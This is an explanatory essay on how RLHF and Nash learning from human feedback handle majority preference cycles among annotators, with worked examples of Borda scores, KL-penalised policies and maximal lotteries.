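# Randomised and deterministic outputs from preference aggregation when there is no Condorcet winner

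## Pairwise preferences, majority cycles and two ways of training on them

Developers of AI language models train them partly on human comparisons. A person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a training method uses many thousands of these judgements to make the model give the favoured kind of response more often. As in elections, majority preferences can form a cycle when people disagree: most people prefer response A to response B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Every response then loses to another. Should the trained model settle on one of them anyway, or should it answer at random, giving each response with some fixed probability?

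Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, gives each response a single score and pushes the model towards the highest-scoring response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that pushes the model towards a mixture of responses whenever no single response beats all the others.

The problem belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on comparisons becomes a form of preference aggregation once the annotators (the people comparing the responses) really disagree. Giving each response a single score then fixes trade-offs among the annotators' values, whether or not anyone chose those trade-offs.

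### Terms

A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response to a prompt. A *deterministic policy* puts all its probability on one response, while a *mixed policy* gives two or more responses positive probability. Under a mixed policy, each user still gets a single response rather than a blend, but someone who asks the same question again may get a different one. Almost every language model strictly has a mixed policy, because it can word the same reply in many ways. Here we care about mixing between replies that differ in substance, so it helps to count all the wordings of a reply as one response.

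The *preference probability* P(y over y′) is the share of people who prefer response y to response y′, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen person does. If nobody is indifferent, P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) add up to 1. The *majority margin* of y over y′ is P(y over y′) minus P(y′ over y), so a 65% to 35% split in favour of y gives a margin of 0.30. One response beats another if its margin over the other is positive.

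A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to every other response in pairwise comparisons. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. A *majority cycle* is a loop of responses in which a majority prefers each to the next and the last to the first.

A Condorcet winner can exist even when other responses form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses. Three form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every response is then beaten by another, so we can keep moving from each response to one that beats it. Because there are finitely many responses, we must eventually return to one we have already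 visited.

The *top cycle*, also called the Smith set, is the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. It contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and at least three responses if there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties. In the four-response example, the top cycle contains only the fourth response, even though the other three form a majority cycle.

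### Consistent people, inconsistent majority

Suppose a user asks a model whether to change careers. Response A makes a direct recommendation. Response B sets out the arguments on both sides at length. Response C declines to advise and suggests talking to someone who knows the user. The people whose preferences count fall into three groups:

- 40% rank A over B over C. They want the model to commit itself.
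- 35% rank B over C over A. They want care, and dislike a snap recommendation most of all.
- 25% rank C over A over B. They would rather the model stayed out of it, and failing that they want it to be brief.

Nobody in this population is confused. Each person has a complete ranking with no loops in it. The trouble appears only when one adds people up. The 40% group and the 25% group both place A above B, so A beats B with 65%. The 40% group and the 35% group both place B above C, so B beats C with 75%. And the 35% group and the 25% group both place C above A, so C beats A with 60%. The preference probabilities, row over column, are these:

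| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | – | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | – |

There is no Condorcet winner, and the top cycle contains all three responses. If the model always gives A, 60% of people would prefer C. If it always gives B, 65% would prefer A, and if it always gives C, 75% would prefer B.

A person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but majority preferences can form a cycle because each majority is a different combination of groups. Only the 40% group belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C, and it is too small to give A a majority over C by itself. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works through the same arrangement with arbitrary group sizes. Every comparison sets two groups against the third, so the cycle persists as long as each group has less than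 half the population. If the first group grew to 51%, A would beat C and become the Condorcet winner.

In the classic version, each group is exactly one third of the total, so every majority is two to one. This is usually called the Condorcet paradox, after the French philosopher and mathematician who published it in 1785. With equal thirds, the three responses are in identical positions, because relabelling each one as the next in the loop leaves the set of rankings unchanged. Any deterministic choice therefore has to depend on something other than the rankings, such as the order in which the responses appear.

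Unequal shares break that symmetry. A has the most first-choice supporters and the smallest defeat, losing by 20 points while B loses by 30 and C by 50. Someone who wants a single response could argue for A on those grounds, but would need a further principle, such as that narrow defeats count for less. Majority rule alone rules out all three, since a majority prefers another response to each of them.

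Munos and colleagues cite research going back to 1969 on whether individuals have circular preferences, and point out that group preferences can be circular even if no individual's are. A cycle in the data therefore need not mean that annotators were careless, and better instructions or more attentive annotators might not remove it.

The example unrealistically assumes that somebody knows the whole table. Developers only have comparisons from a small number of people, covering a tiny fraction of the responses that a model could give. Both training methods therefore use a neural network to estimate preferences for responses that no annotator saw, and errors in that estimate can create or hide a cycle.

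### RLHF: one score per response

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers take a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example responses of the kind they want. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a numerical score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The human comparisons affect this stage only through the scores.

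Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring y to y′ equal the difference of their scores. Written out, with r for the score:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The reward model predicts that people will split evenly between two responses with equal scores. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring response, and if they differ by 2, it predicts 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

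In one standard justification for the formula, a decision maker perceives each response's true score plus some random noise, and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. A 65% preference for A over B then reflects a modest difference in quality that people perceive imperfectly. In the running example, the same 65% arises because people hold firm, conflicting views. Halpern and colleagues note that, without information on how strongly people feel, one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A developer who treats disagreement as noise is therefore making an assumption that may be impossible to check against the data.

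The formula also cannot represent cycles. To reproduce the 65% who prefer A to B and the 75% who prefer B to C, A's score must exceed B's by 0.62 and B's must exceed C's by 1.10. A's score then exceeds C's by 1.72, so the model predicts that 85% of people prefer A to C, but in the example 40% do. No other formula linking scores to preferences would help. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. The fitting procedure still returns scores when there is a cycle. In the idealised case, these scores rank responses by their Borda scores, where a response's Borda score is its average preference probability against the others.

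### Nash learning: a contest between policies

Nash learning does not use the score. Munos and colleagues train a *preference model*, a network that reads the prompt and two responses and estimates P(y over y′) directly. Its estimates need not fit a single ranking, so the model can represent a cycle in the annotators' preferences. Policies can be compared in the same way, by drawing one response from each and estimating how likely a random person is to prefer the first policy's response. In the running example, a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time wins 57.5% of comparisons against a policy that always gives C, the average of 40% and 75%. Training then looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. This amounts to a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. Because both players have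 the same options, a policy that solves the game wins at least half the time, on average, against every opponent. If both players adopt it, neither can do better by changing policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt, and without any further penalty, the solution is a *maximal lottery*, a concept that voting theorists had studied long before.

The two pipelines are nonetheless related. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that fitting a preference model restricted to a difference of two scores is equivalent to fitting the Bradley-Terry reward model. Liu and colleagues prove that when people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, without ties, both methods converge to the same response, the Condorcet winner, as the penalty described next shrinks to zero. The extra flexibility of a preference model helps only when preferences depart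 from the Bradley-Terry model, and a majority cycle is the most drastic departure.

### The reference policy and the KL penalty

In practice, both methods use a *KL penalty* to limit how far the new policy moves from the *reference policy*, which is the model before preference training, usually the one that came out of fine-tuning on demonstrations. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, over responses that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gives. RLHF maximises the average score minus τ times this divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

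Nash learning applies such a penalty to each of the two players' policies. Munos and colleagues include it because the preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses typical of the reference policy, and because developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. The penalty also ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium, when it can otherwise have several.

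### Three kinds of randomness

A model may give different responses to the same prompt for reasons that have little to do with divided opinion, and three of these reasons are easy to confuse.

In the running example, Nash learning aims at a mixture of responses. Even with perfect training and no KL penalty, the best policy gives more than one response positive probability. The preference probabilities determine the proportions, which would change if the groups changed in size.

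**Spread left over from the reference policy.** Without the penalty, RLHF gains nothing by mixing, so its best policy always gives the top-scoring response unless several tie. With the penalty, the best policy is mixed. In the form Zeng and colleagues give, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/τ). If there are two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and their scores differ by 1, the lower-scoring one keeps a probability of 27% when τ = 1 and about 0.005% when τ = 0.1. If their scores are equal, they keep the proportions they had before preference training. So an RLHF model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is no evidence that people divide 70 to 30. Under Nash learning with a penalty, the policy combines this leftover spread with the mixed target, and the two are hard to tell apart from the model's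 outputs. Liu and colleagues analyse the limit as τ approaches zero, on the grounds that τ is small in practice. This limit shows each method's target.

**Sampling temperature.** A language model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to a set of probabilities. The temperature, T, is set when the model is used. It changes those probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose a model replies with a single token and has learned to give three possible replies with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Those probabilities are unchanged at T = 1. They become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the first reply approaches 100%. In longer responses, the temperature applies to each token separately, so its effect on the whole response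 is harder to predict. Whoever runs the model can therefore largely undo a mixture that training produced, or make a nearly deterministic policy look varied, without retraining it.

Users do not always have that control. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature on its *sonnet 5* page among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts. Users of models like these cannot get the single most probable response by turning the temperature down.

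## How RLHF turns a cycle into one score and one answer

No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, but RLHF still gives every response a score. In the running example, B scores highest even though 65% of people prefer A to B. This happens because of how the fitting procedure adds up the comparisons, which also explains why the same population can produce a different answer if we choose different comparisons or change the strength of the KL penalty.

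### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and often enough to reveal each preference probability. Suppose also that the scores are free, meaning that the reward model can raise or lower one response's score without affecting the others. Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)) for y over z. Fitting minimises the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choices. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

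L = −Σ P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

with one term for each ordered pair of different responses. At the best fit, the slope of L with respect to each score is zero. Differentiating with respect to r(y) gives, for every response y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z),

where both sums run over the other responses z. The right-hand side is y's Borda total, which is its Borda score multiplied by the number of other responses. The left-hand side is the total that the fitted model predicts. So the model gets every response's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

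Because σ(0) = ½, adding ½ to both sides makes the left-hand side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y itself. The function f is the same for every response and rises with t, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda total.

Halpern and colleagues give this proof and note that its key equation already appears in the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work from the 1920s. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the result for RLHF.

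In the running example, A's Borda total is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, B's is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10, and C's is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. Solving the equations then gives about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The fitted model's predictions are well off the real shares:

| Pair | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
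| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The model predicts the wrong majority in two of the three pairs. Its totals are still correct, since the predicted 48% and 57% add up to 105%, as do the actual 65% and 40%.

B wins because only 25% of people rank it last, against 35% for A and 40% for C. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda rule generally favours responses that many people find acceptable over those with strong support and strong opposition. Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness. In the career example, the winner is the long reply that sets out both sides.

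A real reward model computes all its scores with one network, so a change that improves the fit for one pair also moves other scores. Theorists often study the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of numerical features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that these linear scores cannot implement the Borda rule. They can even violate unanimity by ranking a response below one that every voter likes less. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the same failure can occur when the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or come from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. In their polynomial construction, two groups of voters agree about one pair of nearly identical responses and disagree about every other pair. The disputed comparisons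 determine the shape of the scoring function, which then puts the agreed pair in the wrong order. Large reward models are far more flexible than these, so the Borda ranking is a reasonable first guess at what they learn, but nothing guarantees it for a particular prompt.

### From scores to a policy

As noted earlier, the KL penalty makes RLHF's optimal policy a reweighted version of the reference policy π₀. In symbols, it is

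π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z. If we substitute this for the score in the RLHF objective for any policy π, the reference policy cancels out, and the quantity to maximise becomes

τ log Z − τ · KL(π, π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

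If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, the optimal policy in the running example is:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0% |

The policy therefore becomes deterministic only in the limit as τ approaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that for any positive τ, every response with positive probability under the reference policy still has positive probability after training, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto one response. It does so only in a weak sense, since at τ = 0.01 the probability of C is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

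At τ = 1 the policy's probabilities are fairly close to the sizes of the three groups (40%, 35% and 25%), but this is a coincidence, because the spread comes from the penalty.

The spread also depends on the reference policy. Suppose that before preference training the model gave A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 64% of the time and B 36%, despite B's higher score. At τ = 0.01, it gives B more than 99% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the τ at which two responses become equally likely: the difference in their scores divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. For A and B, this is 0.067 / 1.25, or about 0.054. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell,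 2025) reports that developers typically choose a τ between 0.01 and 0.1, a range that includes 0.054.

### When the scores tie

If each of the three groups is a third of the population, every response has a Borda total of 1, so all the scores are equal. The optimal policy is then the reference policy for any value of τ.

Actual training does not produce exact ties. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) expect that randomness in training would give one response a slightly higher score and push the model towards it, although it is no better than the others. If annotators compare each pair 1,000 times, chance variation in their answers typically produces a difference of about 0.05 between the scores of two responses that are really tied. At τ = 0.1, that difference makes one response 1.6 times as likely as the other. At τ = 0.01, one response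 is about 130 times as likely, so the model would give the same answer nearly every time, and repeating the survey could produce a model that nearly always gives a different one.

With the unequal groups of the running example, the winner depends only a little less on chance. B's Borda total is 0.05 higher than A's. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, A would overtake B by chance about 9% of the time, and with 100 comparisons, about a third of the time.

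### Which pairs the annotators compare

The Borda result assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Pásztor and colleagues show what can happen when one pair is missing from the data. Without that pair, the cycle is no longer a loop but a chain, and scores can fit a chain perfectly. The response at the head of the chain wins. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the results are:

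| Missing pair | Fitted order | Share of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| none | B, A, C | 65% |
| A and C | A, B, C | 99.8% |
| A and B | B, C, A | over 99.9% |
| B and C | C, A, B | 98% |

So any of the three responses can win, depending on which comparison is missing. Each incomplete data set also produces a more decisive policy than the complete one, because none of its comparisons contradict the ranking. A developer who judged only by how well the reward model fits would prefer any of the three incomplete data sets to the complete one.

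Uneven sampling has a similar effect even if no pair is missing. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for comparisons in which developers draw both responses at random from some distribution. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda score, the chance that a person prefers the response to another one drawn from the same distribution, counting a draw of the response itself as half a win. In the running example, B stays ahead of A only if C makes up more than 30% of the draws, because B's lead comes from its large majority over C. C scores highest if A makes up more than half of the draws and B less than a fifth.

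Such imbalances can easily arise by accident. Language models often produce several wordings of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-duplicates can change the learned scores. Suppose the candidates for annotation are four wordings of A, one of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between the wordings of A. The Borda totals against the other five candidates are 2.55 for each wording of A, 2.15 for B and 2.65 for C. C now has the highest score, even though people's preferences are unchanged and C had the lowest score when each answer had one wording.

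Developers usually generate the responses with the same fine-tuned model that serves as the reference policy. The reference policy can therefore affect the result in two ways, through the penalty and through which comparisons determine the scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that the resulting loss in average usefulness is moderate unless the comparisons come from a very different distribution than the reference policy's outputs.

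### Missing a Condorcet winner

When there is a cycle, a majority would object to any answer, so it is hard to call B a mistake. But the Borda rule can also fail to choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people choosing between red, green and blue. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three, a majority, rank blue first, red second and green last, so blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

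If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red is ahead because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green. If each colour's score can vary freely and every pair is compared equally often, red's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than blue's. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, the model would answer red 95% of the time.

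Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding green, which everybody ranks below red, makes red the winner without changing anyone's opinion of red or blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, and their experiments with trained models support the analysis. A defender of the Borda rule could answer that red is the better compromise, because the two people who prefer red rank blue last, below green, while the three who prefer blue all rank red second. But rankings do not measure how strongly people feel, and green's position is only indirect evidence of it.

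### Majority-vote labels and single labels

RLHF chooses blue instead after a small change to the data. Developers can collect several judgements of each pair and train the reward model only on the majority's choice, so that 60% and 100% majorities count the same. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the reward model then ranks responses by the number of others they beat, which is the *Copeland rule*. Blue beats two colours, red one and green none. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, so it always comes first under this rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already keep only the majority's choice, treating the size of the majority as noise.

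After flattening, if the votes contain no cycle, larger score differences always fit them better, so no finite set of scores is the best fit. The gaps between the scores then depend on when training stops or on some other limit, rather than on how divided people were.

The Copeland rule does not settle a cycle either. In the running example each response has one win, so their scores are equal. Majority-vote labels discard the information that separated the three responses, and the optimal policy reverts to the reference policy.

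Most developers have only one person judge each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary RLHF better than its critics suggest. Each recorded preference is then 0% or 100%, as it would be after a majority vote. They prove that under this condition RLHF gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and they offer this as an explanation for RLHF's practical success. They call the property largely incidental, a result of the cost of hiring more annotators.

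The theorem is correct and the method reliably finds the Condorcet winner, but this is the response that wins in the recorded labels, which need not be the one that a majority of people prefer. If a randomly chosen person judges each pair in the earlier example of five people and three colours, blue beats both red and green in the labels with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Red is certain to beat green and has a 40% chance of beating blue, so red is the recorded winner 40% of the time, slightly more often than blue. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle even though the population's preferences do not.

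In the running example, the same procedure records B as the winner 26.3% of the time, A 26.0% and C 15.0%. In the other 32.8% of cases, the labels form a cycle. To save time, a developer might instead ask one person to rank all the responses to a prompt. The labels for that prompt then can't form a cycle, and the recorded winner is that person's favourite.

Both calculations treat each prompt in isolation, but a reward model learns from many similar prompts judged by different people. To the extent that it treats those prompts alike, their single labels average out to the population's preference probabilities, and the fitted scores should move back towards the Borda ranking. The theorem does not cover how far this happens in a large reward model, which is an empirical question.

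### Preference collapse without a cycle

A trained policy can concentrate on one response even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. With only two responses, the model can fit any split short of unanimity, because it only has to match one score difference. If a share p of people prefer y to y′, the fitted score difference is log(p / (1 − p)). The optimal policy then gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/τ), and y′ a probability proportional to π₀(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/τ). Slocum and colleagues derive this formula and show that it also holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

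The exponent 1/τ causes the trouble. At τ = 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power, and at τ = 0.01 to the hundredth. Slocum and colleagues give the example of an 80% to 20% split with τ = 0.1. If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Even a 51% to 49% split becomes 60% to 40% at τ = 0.1, and 98% to 2% at τ = 0.01. The policy matches the population only at τ = 1.

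That match also requires a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider practically impossible in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose 80% of people prefer y, but the reference policy gives y only 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the trained model gives y 31% of the time, so it usually gives the response that the minority prefers. This bias comes entirely from the reference policy, so it occurs even with a perfect reward model. The paper introduced the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which one side's preferences virtually disappear.

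Xiao, Li and colleagues measured how uneven real reference policies are, using two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and calculated how likely the reference model was to give one rather than the other. The probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. After standard RLHF with τ = 1, the average divergence between the trained model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match.

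These measurements confirm that the reference policy can overwhelm the scores, but they cover only the probabilities of exact texts. A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one with the same message. Xiao, Li and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the unevenness. A model could therefore heavily favour one text over another while dividing its answers fairly evenly between the two opinions they express. The experiment does not measure how often the model gives each opinion.

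Researchers disagree about which part of the method to blame. Xiao, Li and colleagues, like Slocum and colleagues, blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising the average score, and says that the penalty merely opposes the resulting pressure. An equation that GX-Chen and colleagues use to analyse the problem shows that these accounts are largely compatible:

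log(π\*(y) / π\*(y′)) = log(π₀(y) / π₀(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′)) / τ.

The left-hand side measures how strongly the trained policy favours y over y′. It can be large because the reference policy already favoured y, which is the bias that Xiao, Li and colleagues identify, or because τ is small compared with the difference in scores. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with τ = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely under the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy would always give the highest-scoring response, so the penalty cannot be the source of this second effect.

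Slocum and colleagues object that the single parameter τ controls two things. The KL divergence combines a reward for spreading probability over many responses with a penalty for giving responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, so raising τ to get more variety also ties the model more closely to that policy. They propose setting the two separately, which is one of several remedies for collapse.

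A cycle weakens the concentrating effect of a small τ. If A and B were the only responses, the 65% preference for A would make its score 0.62 higher than B's, and at τ = 0.1 the model would answer A 99.8% of the time. With C included, wins and losses around the cycle largely cancel out, and the largest difference between any two scores is 0.34. The model then gives the highest-scoring response, now B, only 65% of the time at the same τ. An RLHF model may therefore give more varied answers where majority preferences form a cycle than where they clearly favour one response. The proportions still depend on the group sizes only through the three Borda totals, and reducing τ to 0.01 removes the variety.

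## How Nash learning turns a cycle into a lottery

In the running example, Nash learning aims for a policy that outputs A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. B has the highest score under RLHF but gets the smallest share here. Both the mixing and the proportions follow from the rules of the game between policies.

### The preference game

If the two players choose policies π and π′ for the same prompt, the first player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response from π:

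P(π over π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y over y′),

with one term for each pair of responses, and P(y over y) = ½ when both players give the same response. Without the KL penalty, Nash learning maximises the lowest payoff that π can receive against any π′. With many prompts, the payoff is an average over them. As long as the probabilities for one prompt do not constrain those for another, each prompt has its own game.

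Suppose first that the players can only choose deterministic policies. In the running example, a player who chooses before the opponent should pick A, which wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, C. B guarantees only 35%, and C only 25%. But a player who chooses second, knowing the opponent's response, can always win at least 60% of the time.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this advantage disappears once players can randomise. If a game has finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss, then it has a value v. The first player has a policy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that keeps the first player's average at or below v. The theorem applies to language models because a limit on length makes the number of possible responses finite.

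In the preference game, v must be ½, because both players choose from the same policies and their chances of winning always add up to 1. If v were more than ½, both players could guarantee winning more than half the time, and their chances would add up to more than 1. If v were less than ½, the opponent could guarantee winning more than half the time, and so could the first player by copying the opponent's policy, which is again impossible. So some policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. Any such policy is a maximal lottery, even if it puts all its probability on one response.

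Testing a policy against each individual response is enough to show whether it is a maximal lottery. Its win rate against a mixed policy is an average of its win rates against individual responses, so if it wins at least half the time against each response, it also does so against every mixture.

### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the game has a deterministic equilibrium if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. In that case, the only equilibrium is to always give the Condorcet winner.

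Suppose that always giving some response y\* is a maximal lottery. Then y\* wins at least half the time against every other response. Since there are no ties, it wins more than half the time, so it is the Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner y\* wins more than half the time against every other response and exactly half the time against itself, so always giving y\* is a maximal lottery.

Any policy that sometimes gives something other than y\* will lose more than half the time to an opponent that always gives y\*. The opponent wins half the time when both responses are y\* and more than half the time when they differ.

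The running example has no Condorcet winner, so its solution must be mixed. Liu and colleagues note that Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper published a similar result in 2012 for symmetric two-player zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. The 2012 result is that such a game has a deterministic equilibrium unless it is a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, in which every option loses to some other option. The newer theorem adds that the equilibrium is unique.

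Without the no-ties condition, the solution may not be unique. If two responses tie with each other and beat all the others, each is a solution by itself, and so is any mixture of the two. The preference probabilities then don't determine the proportions of the mixture. Halpern and colleagues describe such cases as exceptional, since nearly every set of majority margins has only one maximal lottery.

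Without ties, a mixed solution must contain at least three responses. Suppose a policy mixes only two, y and z, and a majority prefers y to z. An opponent that always gives y wins half the time when the policy gives y and more than half the time when it gives z, so the policy loses on average. In the running example, the even mixture of A and B beats C, but A beats that mixture 57.5% of the time.

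### Solving the running example

All three responses must therefore appear in the lottery, and each must win exactly half the time against it. No response can win more than half the time, or the lottery would not be a solution. The lottery wins exactly half the time against itself, and that result is a weighted average of the results for A, B and C, so no response can win less than half the time either.

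The majority margins are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C, and 0.20 for C over A. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of A, B and C in the lottery. When A plays against the lottery, it has a margin of 0.30 whenever the lottery gives B and a margin of −0.20 whenever it gives C. For A to break even, we need

0.30 · b = 0.20 · c.

The same reasoning for B and C gives

0.50 · c = 0.30 · a and 0.20 · a = 0.50 · b.

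The solution is a : b : c = 0.50 : 0.20 : 0.30. These numbers already add up to 1, so the lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The following table checks the result, showing how often each response wins against each part of the lottery:

| | Against A (50% of the time) | Against B (20%) | Against C (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
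| C | 60% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

In any cycle of three responses, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's share therefore depends on the margin by which B beats C. When that margin is wide, B does well against any lottery that contains much C. Only A beats B, so the lottery must contain a lot of A to stop B from winning more than half the time.

The sizes of the three groups give the same probabilities. In this example, each response's probability equals 1 minus twice the share of people who rank it second. Those shares are 25% for A, 40% for B and 35% for C, so the probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%.

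B leads under RLHF because a large majority prefers it to C. In the game, that majority helps only when the opponent plays C, and an opponent who expects B can play A, which beats B.

However, the lottery only draws with a policy that always gives B, because each of the three responses wins exactly half the time against the lottery. For the same reason, it draws with any other mixture of the three. The lottery's advantage is only in its worst case. No policy beats it, whereas a policy that always gives B loses 65% of the time to one that always gives A.

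The lottery's probabilities can also change abruptly. Suppose the group that ranks A first grows from 40% to 49%, while the other two shrink in proportion. The lottery then gives A 57.5% of the time, B 2% and C 40.5%. If that group reaches 51%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%. A KL penalty would smooth this jump.

### Responses that the lottery leaves out

Nash learning can produce a deterministic policy even when some of the responses form a majority cycle. In the earlier four-response example from Liu and colleagues, it always gives the fourth response, which narrowly beats the three in the cycle, even though nearly half the population would prefer any one of the others. Nash learning can therefore produce preference collapse too, in this case on the Condorcet winner.

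A small change in opinion makes this policy very different. In the same example, response 1 beats response 2 with 51%, 2 beats 3 with 51%, and 3 beats 1 with 54%. Suppose response 4's share against response 3 falls from 51% to 49%, and nothing else changes. There is then no Condorcet winner, and the solution gives response 3 half the time and responses 2 and 4 a quarter of the time each. This two-point change in one comparison cuts response 4's probability from 100% to 25%. Chance could easily cause such a change, since in a sample of 1,000 comparisons, a response that 51% of people prefer comes out behind about a quarter of the time.

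Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the responses sort into layers in exactly one way. Each layer is either a single response or a set that forms a cycle, and every response beats everything in the layers below. The first layer is the top cycle, and a maximal lottery gives only responses from that layer.

To see why, suppose a lottery sometimes gives responses from outside the top cycle. If it gives nothing else, any member of the top cycle beats it. Otherwise, let an opponent give only the lottery's top-cycle responses, in the same relative proportions. The opponent wins half the time on average when the lottery gives a top-cycle response, because both then draw from the same distribution, and more than half the time when the lottery gives any other response. The opponent therefore beats the lottery, so the lottery cannot be a solution.

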